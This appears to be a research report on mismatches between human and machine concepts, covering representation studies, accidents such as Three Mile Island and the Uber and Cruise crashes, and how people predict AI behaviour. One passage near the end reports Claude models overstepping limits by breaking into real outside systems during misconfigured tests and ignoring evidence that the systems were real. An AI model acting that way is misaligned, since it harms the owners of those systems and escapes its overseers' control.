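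A score that survives this correction still depends on which objects are in the test, since ripeness can't be distinguished from yellow light in photographs like the grower's first eight. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. An activation that rises whenever ripe fruit appears under yellow lamps correlates with both the fruit and the lamps, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of them it represents.

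### Vision networks and broad categories

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the odd-one-out task to find out where vision networks differ from people. They collected human judgements at three levels, using sets of pictures from broadly different categories, sets from within a single category, and sets that tested the boundary between two classes. They then measured how often each network matched the majority human answer, before and after extra training on human-like judgements.

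| Judgement | Agreement among people | Networks before extra training | Networks after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Within one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| At class boundaries | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

A network can beat the figure for people because the target is the majority answer, from which individual people often depart.

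Before the extra training, the networks did best at distinguishing between the classes labeled in ordinary training data. At the broadest level, the worst network did barely better than chance. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to represent dogs and fish as members of a larger group. Google's large text-and-image models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks, so adding language on a large scale did not remove the problem.

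The extra training worked in stages because human judgements are expensive to collect. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large network to fit an existing set of human odd-one-out choices. They then used that network to produce a much bigger set of artificial judgements, and trained other networks to reproduce them. The retrained networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

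Michie and Johnston expected that making machines think in human terms would reduce their performance somewhat, but in this study it mostly improved performance. Retraining helped in 32 of 40 comparisons where networks had to learn new classes from one example each, and it raised accuracy on a set of especially misleading photographs by up to 9.5 percentage points. Mouton and colleagues found that suppressing features people cannot see reduced performance, so the effect may depend on whether engineers add human structure to a network or remove useful features. Matching people's similarity judgements also falls far short of giving reasons that a person could follow.

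### Language models and typical birds

Most people consider some members of a category better examples than others, such as a robin over a penguin as an example of a bird. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) looked for this structure in more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For each model, a standard algorithm grouped the words by the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

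The groups matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. But the models reflected typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues ranked birds such as "robin" by how close their numbers were to those for "bird", then compared the ranking with human ratings of typicality. For most models the correlation was below 0.2.

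They then compared how economically people and models group things. Their measure adds two costs:

total cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight items fall into two groups of four, knowing the group narrows eight possibilities to four, so the complexity is one bit. If each item has its own group, the complexity is three bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's list of numbers and the centre of its group, and β sets how much weight distortion gets. A few large groups keep complexity low but raise distortion, because they put different things together.

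By this measure, the models' groups always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail because it helps them reason flexibly. But the comparison was probably unfair, because distortion is measured in the models' own number space and the sorting algorithm minimises exactly that distortion. This gave its groups a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

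The typicality result does not have this weakness, but it concerns the models' internal numbers, not their answers. A model could do badly on this measure and still say, when asked, that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internals, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

### Detecting a missing concept

These comparisons start from concepts that people already have, so they could miss one that only the machine uses. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect such a concept from the apparent contradictions it creates between familiar ones. They imagine a flat-earther who describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles, and who expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, a diver who goes deeper gets closer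 to both poles. This seems contradictory to the flat-earther, who has no concept of depth.

To look for this in a network, Parisini and colleagues train a model to predict concepts that people have named. Separately, they use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's activations down into recurring components without any human labels. They then compare two named concepts, r and l, with one component, j. If Z is the similarity between the two named concepts, and Sᵣ and Sₗ are their similarities to the component, the three are frustrated when

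sign of Z ≠ sign of (Sᵣ × Sₗ)

For the diver, both distances fall as depth increases, so Sᵣ and Sₗ are negative and their product is positive. Across the Earth's surface, one distance rises as the other falls, contrary to what one would expect, so Z is negative.

The similarities must also account for the task. Parisini and colleagues give more weight to differences in activation that would change the network's answer, especially in borderline cases. In 50 simulations of the pole example, the weighted score distinguished a round Earth from a flat one (p = 0.005), but a score based on ordinary distances did not (p = 0.12). In 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of models limited to the named concepts, but hardly affected networks without this limit. The task had not become harder, so the loss must have come from the incomplete list of concepts.

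They also ran two tests on real data. In one, the task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using positive and negative sentiment as the named concepts but leaving out the sentiment's intensity. In the other, it was to tell gulls from terns. Frustration fell in both when they added the missing concept, but the drop was barely significant (p = 0.0488). They had chosen the missing concepts in advance because they knew that omitting them would cause frustration. The method can evidently detect a gap that someone already knows about. Finding an unknown gap would be much more useful, but a person would still have to work out what the component meant.

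### Will larger models come to share our concepts?

Some researchers expect the differences to shrink as models grow. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should develop similar representations.

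Their evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each one, they listed the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision network and the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score was the share of entries that the two lists had in common, counting a picture and its own caption as the same entry. More capable language models scored higher.

Agreement between two machines does not show that they agree with people, but the hypothesis can be extended to human brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains share the same ideal representation, larger models should match brain activity better. Some evidence supports a link of this kind. According to *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that convergence among networks is associated with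 how well they predict representations in the brain. That finding applies to whole collections of stimuli, and agreement can be much stronger for some pictures than for others.

The strongest recent evidence for convergence comes from the results that held up when Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a measure of overall structure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity did not rise systematically with model size. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

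Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is more than superficial. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models may have the same nearest neighbour for a car because few other pictures resemble it. In a bigger collection, the vision network's nearest picture might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption might describe the same make of car from any angle. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of neighbours that a vision network and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours.

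Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, which suggests that the agreement Gröger and colleagues found is similarly coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the overall and nearest-neighbour measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

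The trend towards agreement also seems to have slowed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, agreement did not keep rising with ability when ability was judged by reasoning and general knowledge, though it partly did when ability was judged by older language tests. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 250 words. Model size made little difference in Shani and colleagues' study, where BERT, a language model with 340 million adjustable numbers, matched human categories as closely as models a hundred times larger did.

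*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation on philosophical grounds. In the Platonic hypothesis, the underlying reality is a probability distribution over events, which is not itself a representation. It is therefore unclear how representations could converge on it.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people. They add that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a language model's response. Reznik and colleagues' results support the prediction about adversarial examples, since even networks trained to resist them still grouped pictures differently from people. But a persistent gap is not necessarily growing, and a superhuman system might simply use familiar concepts faster and more consistently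 than any person.

The evidence so far fits neither prediction well. Larger models share many broad groupings with one another and with people, but increasing size has not reliably made their finer distinctions match people's. Training models directly to match human judgements has helped more than size alone. AlphaZero shows that a superhuman program can have concepts that even grandmasters lack. But none of these studies tracks a single measure of agreement with people as systems go from below human ability to above it, which testing Hewitt and colleagues' prediction would require.

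## What accidents have come from people and machines reading a situation differently?

Michie feared that supervisors who could not follow a machine's reasoning would let it do harm, or overrule it when it was right. A crash supports this fear if the people and the machine classified the situation differently, and someone would have acted differently had they known this. The involvement of a confusing machine is not enough, because serious accidents nearly always have several causes. Some of the clearest cases involve machines that did not use machine learning.

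### A lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a minor fault shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. When the pressure dropped, the control system signalled the valve to close, but the valve stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of the system's capacity.

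During the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but a lamp on the control panel led them to believe that the relief valve was shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the lamp showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The plant had added the lamp because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

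The operators took "closed" to mean that the valve was closed, but the circuit behind the lamp registered only the command sent to the valve. The command and the valve's position match whenever the valve works, just as ripe fruit and yellow lamps went together in the tomato grower's first eight photographs. They differ when the valve sticks, which is the situation the lamp was meant to reveal.

A second reading misled the operators in a similar way. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself. The operators watched the level in the pressuriser, the tank beneath the valve, because it normally indicates how much water the whole system holds. With the valve open, this level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned to fear overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

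At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The National Academies' *Human-System Interface Design*, written by a panel that the US nuclear regulator later commissioned, describes such control rooms as usually having one display for each measurement. The panel objects that making every reading legible does not ensure that people will look at the right one at the right time. No display at Three Mile Island directly showed that coolant was escaping, so the operators had to infer it from pressures, temperatures and levels, some of which were misleading.

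The lamp was one of several causes. The President's Commission found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared, and the National Academies panel added questionable emergency procedures and a control room poorly designed for people. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Commission regarded inappropriate operator action as the major factor but did not hold the operators entirely to blame. *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* (Meshkati, 1991) gives a reason to be careful about blaming operators. Citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, it notes that blaming the design means expensive rebuilding and blaming managers threatens the people in charge, whereas blaming operators leaves the system as it was.

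The Three Mile Island accident supports Michie's point that people need information in a form they can think with. It is not evidence about strange machine reasoning, because the equipment that misled the operators did no reasoning.

### Two meanings for one number

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

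The pilots used one knob and one small display to tell the autopilot how steeply to descend, and a separate button switched between two modes. In one mode the number was an angle, so −3.3 meant 3.3 degrees below the horizontal. In the other it was a rate in hundreds of feet per minute, so −33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

The approach called for a descent of about 3.3 degrees. At a speed of 150 knots, which is about 15,200 feet per minute, that angle gives

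15,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet per minute

The aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute. Official French investigators could not establish with certainty what the pilots had done, because flight recorders don't show what a pilot intended a number to mean. The pilots probably entered the digits for a descent angle while the autopilot was in the mode that reads them as a rate of descent.

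Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, analysed this kind of accident in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a machine but is wrong in its current mode. Older machines changed mode only when someone operated a switch, so people could keep track of the mode by remembering what they had done. Sarter and Woods point out that a modern autopilot can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing.

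The Strasbourg accident closely fits the definition of concept mismatch. The pilots and the autopilot used the same digits for different things, and the actions of each made sense under its own interpretation. The pilots would surely have acted differently had they known the autopilot would descend almost four times too fast towards high ground. The aircraft also had no ground-proximity warning system, neither pilot had much experience of the A320, and neither noticed the rate of descent in time.

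The case gives weaker support to Michie's argument about complexity, because both modes were simple and the pilots could have explained either of them. They were wrong about which mode was active, a problem that a clearer display could address. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate with four digits, so that −3300 no longer looks like an angle.

### The ironies of automation

A supervisor can lose track of even a simple machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, and include taking over when something goes wrong. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand loses the skill to do so, but needs it when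 the process behaves abnormally.

Watching a machine is at least as hard as taking over from it, and there is less to see when the machine is more reliable. Bainbridge cites experiments from the 1940s in which people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

She also describes a difficulty much like that of Michie's two supervisors. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check that decision in real time by the same method. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers thought inadequate.

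The National Academies panel found that automation can also remove information by accident. In some plants, mechanical counters showed the position of a device under automatic control and happened to click when it moved, and operators learned to follow the controller by ear. Nobody had designed the clicks as a display, so a silent electronic replacement could easily have removed them. Another plant replaced its wall of alarm tiles with a computerised chronological list, but had to go back to the tiles because operators had been reading patterns in the positions of the lit tiles, which the list didn't show.

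Bainbridge's argument limits what Michie's remedy could achieve. Even if a machine reasoned entirely in human concepts, its supervisor might stop following what it was doing after hours with nothing to do. The panel therefore suggests keeping the level of automation high while giving the supervisor a constant, active role in control.

### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point where there was no crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's records, so this is one of the best-documented cases of a machine misreading a scene.

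The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of driving along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

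Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history. Without that history, it had no earlier position to compare with the current one. Two positions half a second apart are enough to show an object's direction and speed, which a single position can't show. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
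|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 45 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
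| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Until the last two rows, the prediction was "stationary" each time the class had just changed, and "along the next lane" once a class had lasted long enough to build up some history. Both were wrong, because she was walking steadily across the road, a possibility that does not appear in the table. The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could have predicted that she would cross only from her movement, and only while her class stayed the same.

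The delay mattered because the car had room to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts it about 48 metres from the point of impact when 2.5 seconds remained. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At full permitted braking the stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

or about 42 metres if the braking builds up as gradually as the software required. By 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres were left and the permitted braking could no longer stop the car in time.

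At that point the software recognised an emergency, but its design delayed and limited the braking. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, if maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

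The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one and rarely checked what operators were doing, although it had cameras it could have used to do so.

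Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

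The software's concepts did not match a person's. When a person changes their mind about whether a distant shape is a bicycle or a pedestrian, they still know it is the same thing and has been moving to the right. In the software, a change of class effectively produced a new object with no past. The software also did not allow for people crossing the road between crossings, although Uber's operator training covered that hazard and its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times.

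But the mismatch did not mislead the operator, who wasn't watching the road. An attentive operator could have braked without knowing anything about the software, and the NTSB concluded that one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Michie's warning applies better to the software's designers, who apparently did not foresee how their rules would combine. Machine learning may explain why the class kept changing, but engineers had decided that a change of class should erase the history.

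The Tempe crash also shows the limits of human-readable categories. "Vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" are ordinary words, and anyone reading them on a screen might have assumed they had their usual implications. The labels did help investigators follow the record line by line after the crash. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In Uber's own simulation, a later version classed the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That result is encouraging, but the simulation tested the change only on the crash that prompted it.

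### The collision in San Francisco

The next case seems an even clearer example of a machine missing what any person would see. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman crossing against the signal passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked late, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. It almost immediately moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

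According to an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, the software chose its response to any collision based on how severe the impact seemed and where on the car it occurred. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over out of traffic after this kind of side collision.

The software used the last tracked position of the object it had hit to work out where the impact had been. Just before impact, the taxi's own bodywork hid nearly all of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and registered a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and should have had no reason to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it moved off to find a better place to stop.

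The taxi stopped nearly nine seconds after the impact. The woman's body was resisting the wheels, and although a camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, the software registered the mismatch in wheel rotation as a fault in the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it had not stopped for this supposed fault.

Exponent found that losing track of whether the object was a pedestrian did not affect what the software did after the collision, because it treated every object other than a vehicle as though it might be a person. The software's mistake was about where the pedestrian was. Cruise's recall notice, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), likewise describes a frontal impact that the software wrongly classified as a side impact. The software's concept of a side impact matched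 the human one, but the software wrongly registered one here, so the error was closer to a faulty instrument reading than to a concept mismatch.

The taxi's earlier failure to anticipate the Nissan hitting the woman is a better candidate for a missing concept. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. But the software was checking only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. A human driver who saw that someone was about to be hit in the next lane would expect trouble and might slow down. The taxi kept accelerating, from about 13.5 mph as she left its lane to 17.6 mph when the Nissan struck her. Just after that impact, the taxi tracked her only intermittently, and it finally braked because something was occupying the road ahead. Koopman argues that a system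 should not "forget" a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much that concept would have helped. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Koopman, using figures from the same analysis, says the taxi would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Both agree that, after the impact, an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

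Nobody could correct the software in time. Staff at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected within about five seconds. One later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. They read the scene correctly, but the car had not waited for their input. Michie and Johnston wanted supervisors to be able to question and overrule a decision, but the staff had no time to do either, and a human-readable explanation would have arrived too late.

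Koopman finds one real confusion of concepts in the industry's term for the stop that the taxi was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition". The technical standard defines this only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but the phrase sounds as if the car will choose the safest available action. Moving with a person under the car was therefore consistent with the standard's definition, even though it was absurd by the ordinary meaning of the words. It is hard to tell whether the phrase misled anyone at Cruise, but Koopman considers the automatic manoeuvre a poor design choice.

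Cruise updated the software in its supervised test fleet and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. Before the update, Cruise estimated, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. If such collisions occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of meeting at least one in *m* miles is

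1 − e^(−m/M)

where *M* is the average distance between them. For five million miles, this gives between about 5% and 39%. The good record was therefore weak evidence that the software could handle a person under the car, much as the tomato program's perfect score came entirely from the grower's usual routine.

After the collision, Cruise's staff concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first impact. They did not bring up the dragging in their initial meetings with state and federal regulators. California then suspended the company's permits. Koopman suggests that Cruise had to stop operating mainly because of this failure of communication, more than because of the collision.

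### The model that thought asthma was protective

A near miss in medicine is the best example of people misunderstanding a concept that a machine had learned from data, which was not the cause of either road accident. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Rich Caruana, who had worked on it, and his colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

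Another team had trained a system on the same data, and this system expressed what it learned as readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule correctly summarized the data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Because doctors knew of the danger, hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

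A true pattern could lead to a deadly decision. In an example with invented numbers, all patients with asthma receive intensive care and 5% of them die, compared with 11% of other patients. A model that learns from these records will predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. If 20% of them would die without intensive care, a hospital that uses the model to send them home will raise their death rate from 5% to 20%. The records contain no patients with asthma who went without intensive care, so nothing in them contradicts the model.

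An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem either, because researchers normally test a model on patients they held back from training, and those patients received the same care as the ones in the training data. The neural network could have kept making accurate predictions until a hospital acted on them.

Here the word "risk" covered two different concepts. The doctors meant the danger a patient was in on arrival, before anyone had decided what to do, while the models learned the patient's chance of death after the hospital's usual care. The two differ most for the patients whom doctors worry about most, because those patients receive the most care.

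This case supports Michie most directly. The system had learned from data, its internal representation was hard to read, and its users could easily have misunderstood its output. Someone noticed the danger only because a different program had expressed the same pattern as a readable rule. The researchers could have removed the effect of asthma from the network, but they worried that it had learned other patterns of this kind that no readable rule had exposed, so they chose a simpler and less accurate model.

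The decision meant giving up accuracy in ranking patients by risk. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.86 and the simpler model scored 0.77. Michie and Johnston had argued for giving up some performance in exchange for transparency, and here the loss was substantial. Nobody put the network to use, so we can't know whether it would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Doctors might have ignored its predictions about asthma, which they had good reason to distrust, but a less familiar misleading pattern would have been harder to catch.

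Being able to read the rule about asthma was not quite enough to recognize the problem. Only people who knew some medicine found the rule alarming, and even they could not explain it without knowing how hospitals treated such patients. A reader without that knowledge might have taken the rule for a discovery.

### When people and machine share the same mistake

Some more recent incidents only partly fit this subject. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and the models were connected to the internet.

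So far this resembles the 1979 incident in which a training tape set off a missile alert. The models and the people testing them had the same false description of the situation. Both could have used "simulation" in the same sense, so the tests could have gone wrong without any difference in concepts.

But the false description was only part of the cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intends. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these incidents. A more careful agent with the same instructions could have stopped to ask, as the human driver in San Francisco would have stopped to look under the car.

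## How well do people predict what a learned system will do?

Most people who rely on a learned system never see how it works. They build a mental model of it by watching it succeed and fail, and use that model to decide when to trust it. The assistant in the packing shed did this well after noticing what happened under the lamps. The grower had the same program but did this badly.

### From a few observations to a mental model

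*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology from the 1980s to describe how a mental model forms. A person recognises something the system responds to, represents it as an idea, and uses the idea to predict what the system will do in the next case. If the prediction fails, the person revises the idea.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, reported preliminary experiments in which people watched a "black box" system fail and worked out rules for its behaviour. The rules used terms that, like "small", have no sharp boundaries, but they predicted the system's responses effectively.

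Sheridan also proposed measuring how far a person's expectations are from the truth. One of the measures is

miscalibration = sum of q × log₂(q / p)

where q is the true probability of each outcome and p is the probability the person gives it. Suppose a system fails in 10% of cases. A supervisor who expects it to fail in 5% has a miscalibration of 0.03 bits, and one who expects 1% has 0.21 bits. For a supervisor who is certain that it never fails, the figure is infinite. Sheridan thought this made sense, because under the standard rule for updating beliefs, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Real people are less rigid, but someone who has never thought of a possibility is in a similar position, as the grower was with the lamps.

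### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People also fill gaps in their mental model of a system with what they know about other people. Someone who can answer university physics questions can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, because they had to learn arithmetic first. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to distrust this inference for machines. People learn from a few examples using common sense and an understanding of causes, while statistical systems mostly learn correlations from large amounts of data. A machine may therefore have a difficult skill but lack an easier one that a person would have had to learn first.

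A more capable model can be less useful if people overestimate what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical language models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon sees that A can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and always gets a correct answer. The same user sees B solve a hard calculus problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If the user asks equally many questions in each, B is right only two-thirds of the time.

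Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks to study how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained the language model BERT to find pairs that would change people's minds, and then used it to predict reactions to new pairs. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

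Some of the participants' inferences from one question to another were wrong even when the questions were nearly identical. In one case, Llama-2, a language model from Meta, correctly answered a question about which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer another question of the same form, but it got that one wrong.

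Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well their answers fitted people's predicted expectations. For each question the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a result between 0 and 1. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, did best by this standard, with 0.569. An α of 99 suits a user who wants to be 99% sure. Here GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

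The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. Their scores are better evidence of false confidence in general than of a difference between large and small models. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score near 0.38 means people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. All eight models scored near 0.38, and the best and worst differed by only 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions of what people would think after seeing one answer, whereas regular users see many.

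Regular users can also read how a model justifies its answer, but this does not necessarily help. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read explanations from three language models and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

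One study looked for two gaps between people and the models whose answers they judged. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the person's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's true accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, so that an explanation began by expressing doubt when that confidence was low.

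Participants may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because they expected easier questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Those expectations would not explain the discrimination gap, however. The models' internal numbers contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the ordinary explanations did not include it.

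### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict even a very complex program if the concept behind its behaviour meets three criteria, one for each step in forming a mental model. The concept must be available, meaning it comes readily to mind in that setting. It must be compact, so that a person can hold it as a single idea. And it must be aligned, which here means the person and the program apply it to the same cases in the same way. The concept behind a neural network that accurately separates cats from dogs would meet all three, although the network's calculations lie far outside Michie's human window.

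They tested this in an experiment with 1,250 people in the United States, after preregistering their hypothesis and analysis. Each participant saw political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no information about the algorithm. After studying the feed for at least a minute, participants answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. In each question, they chose which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

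| Criteria the algorithm met | What it ranked posts by | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All three | likes; recency; severe toxicity; factual presentation; writing quality | 79.6% or more for each |
| Available and aligned | a ratio of likes, retweets and views; three other complicated combinations | about 60% or less |
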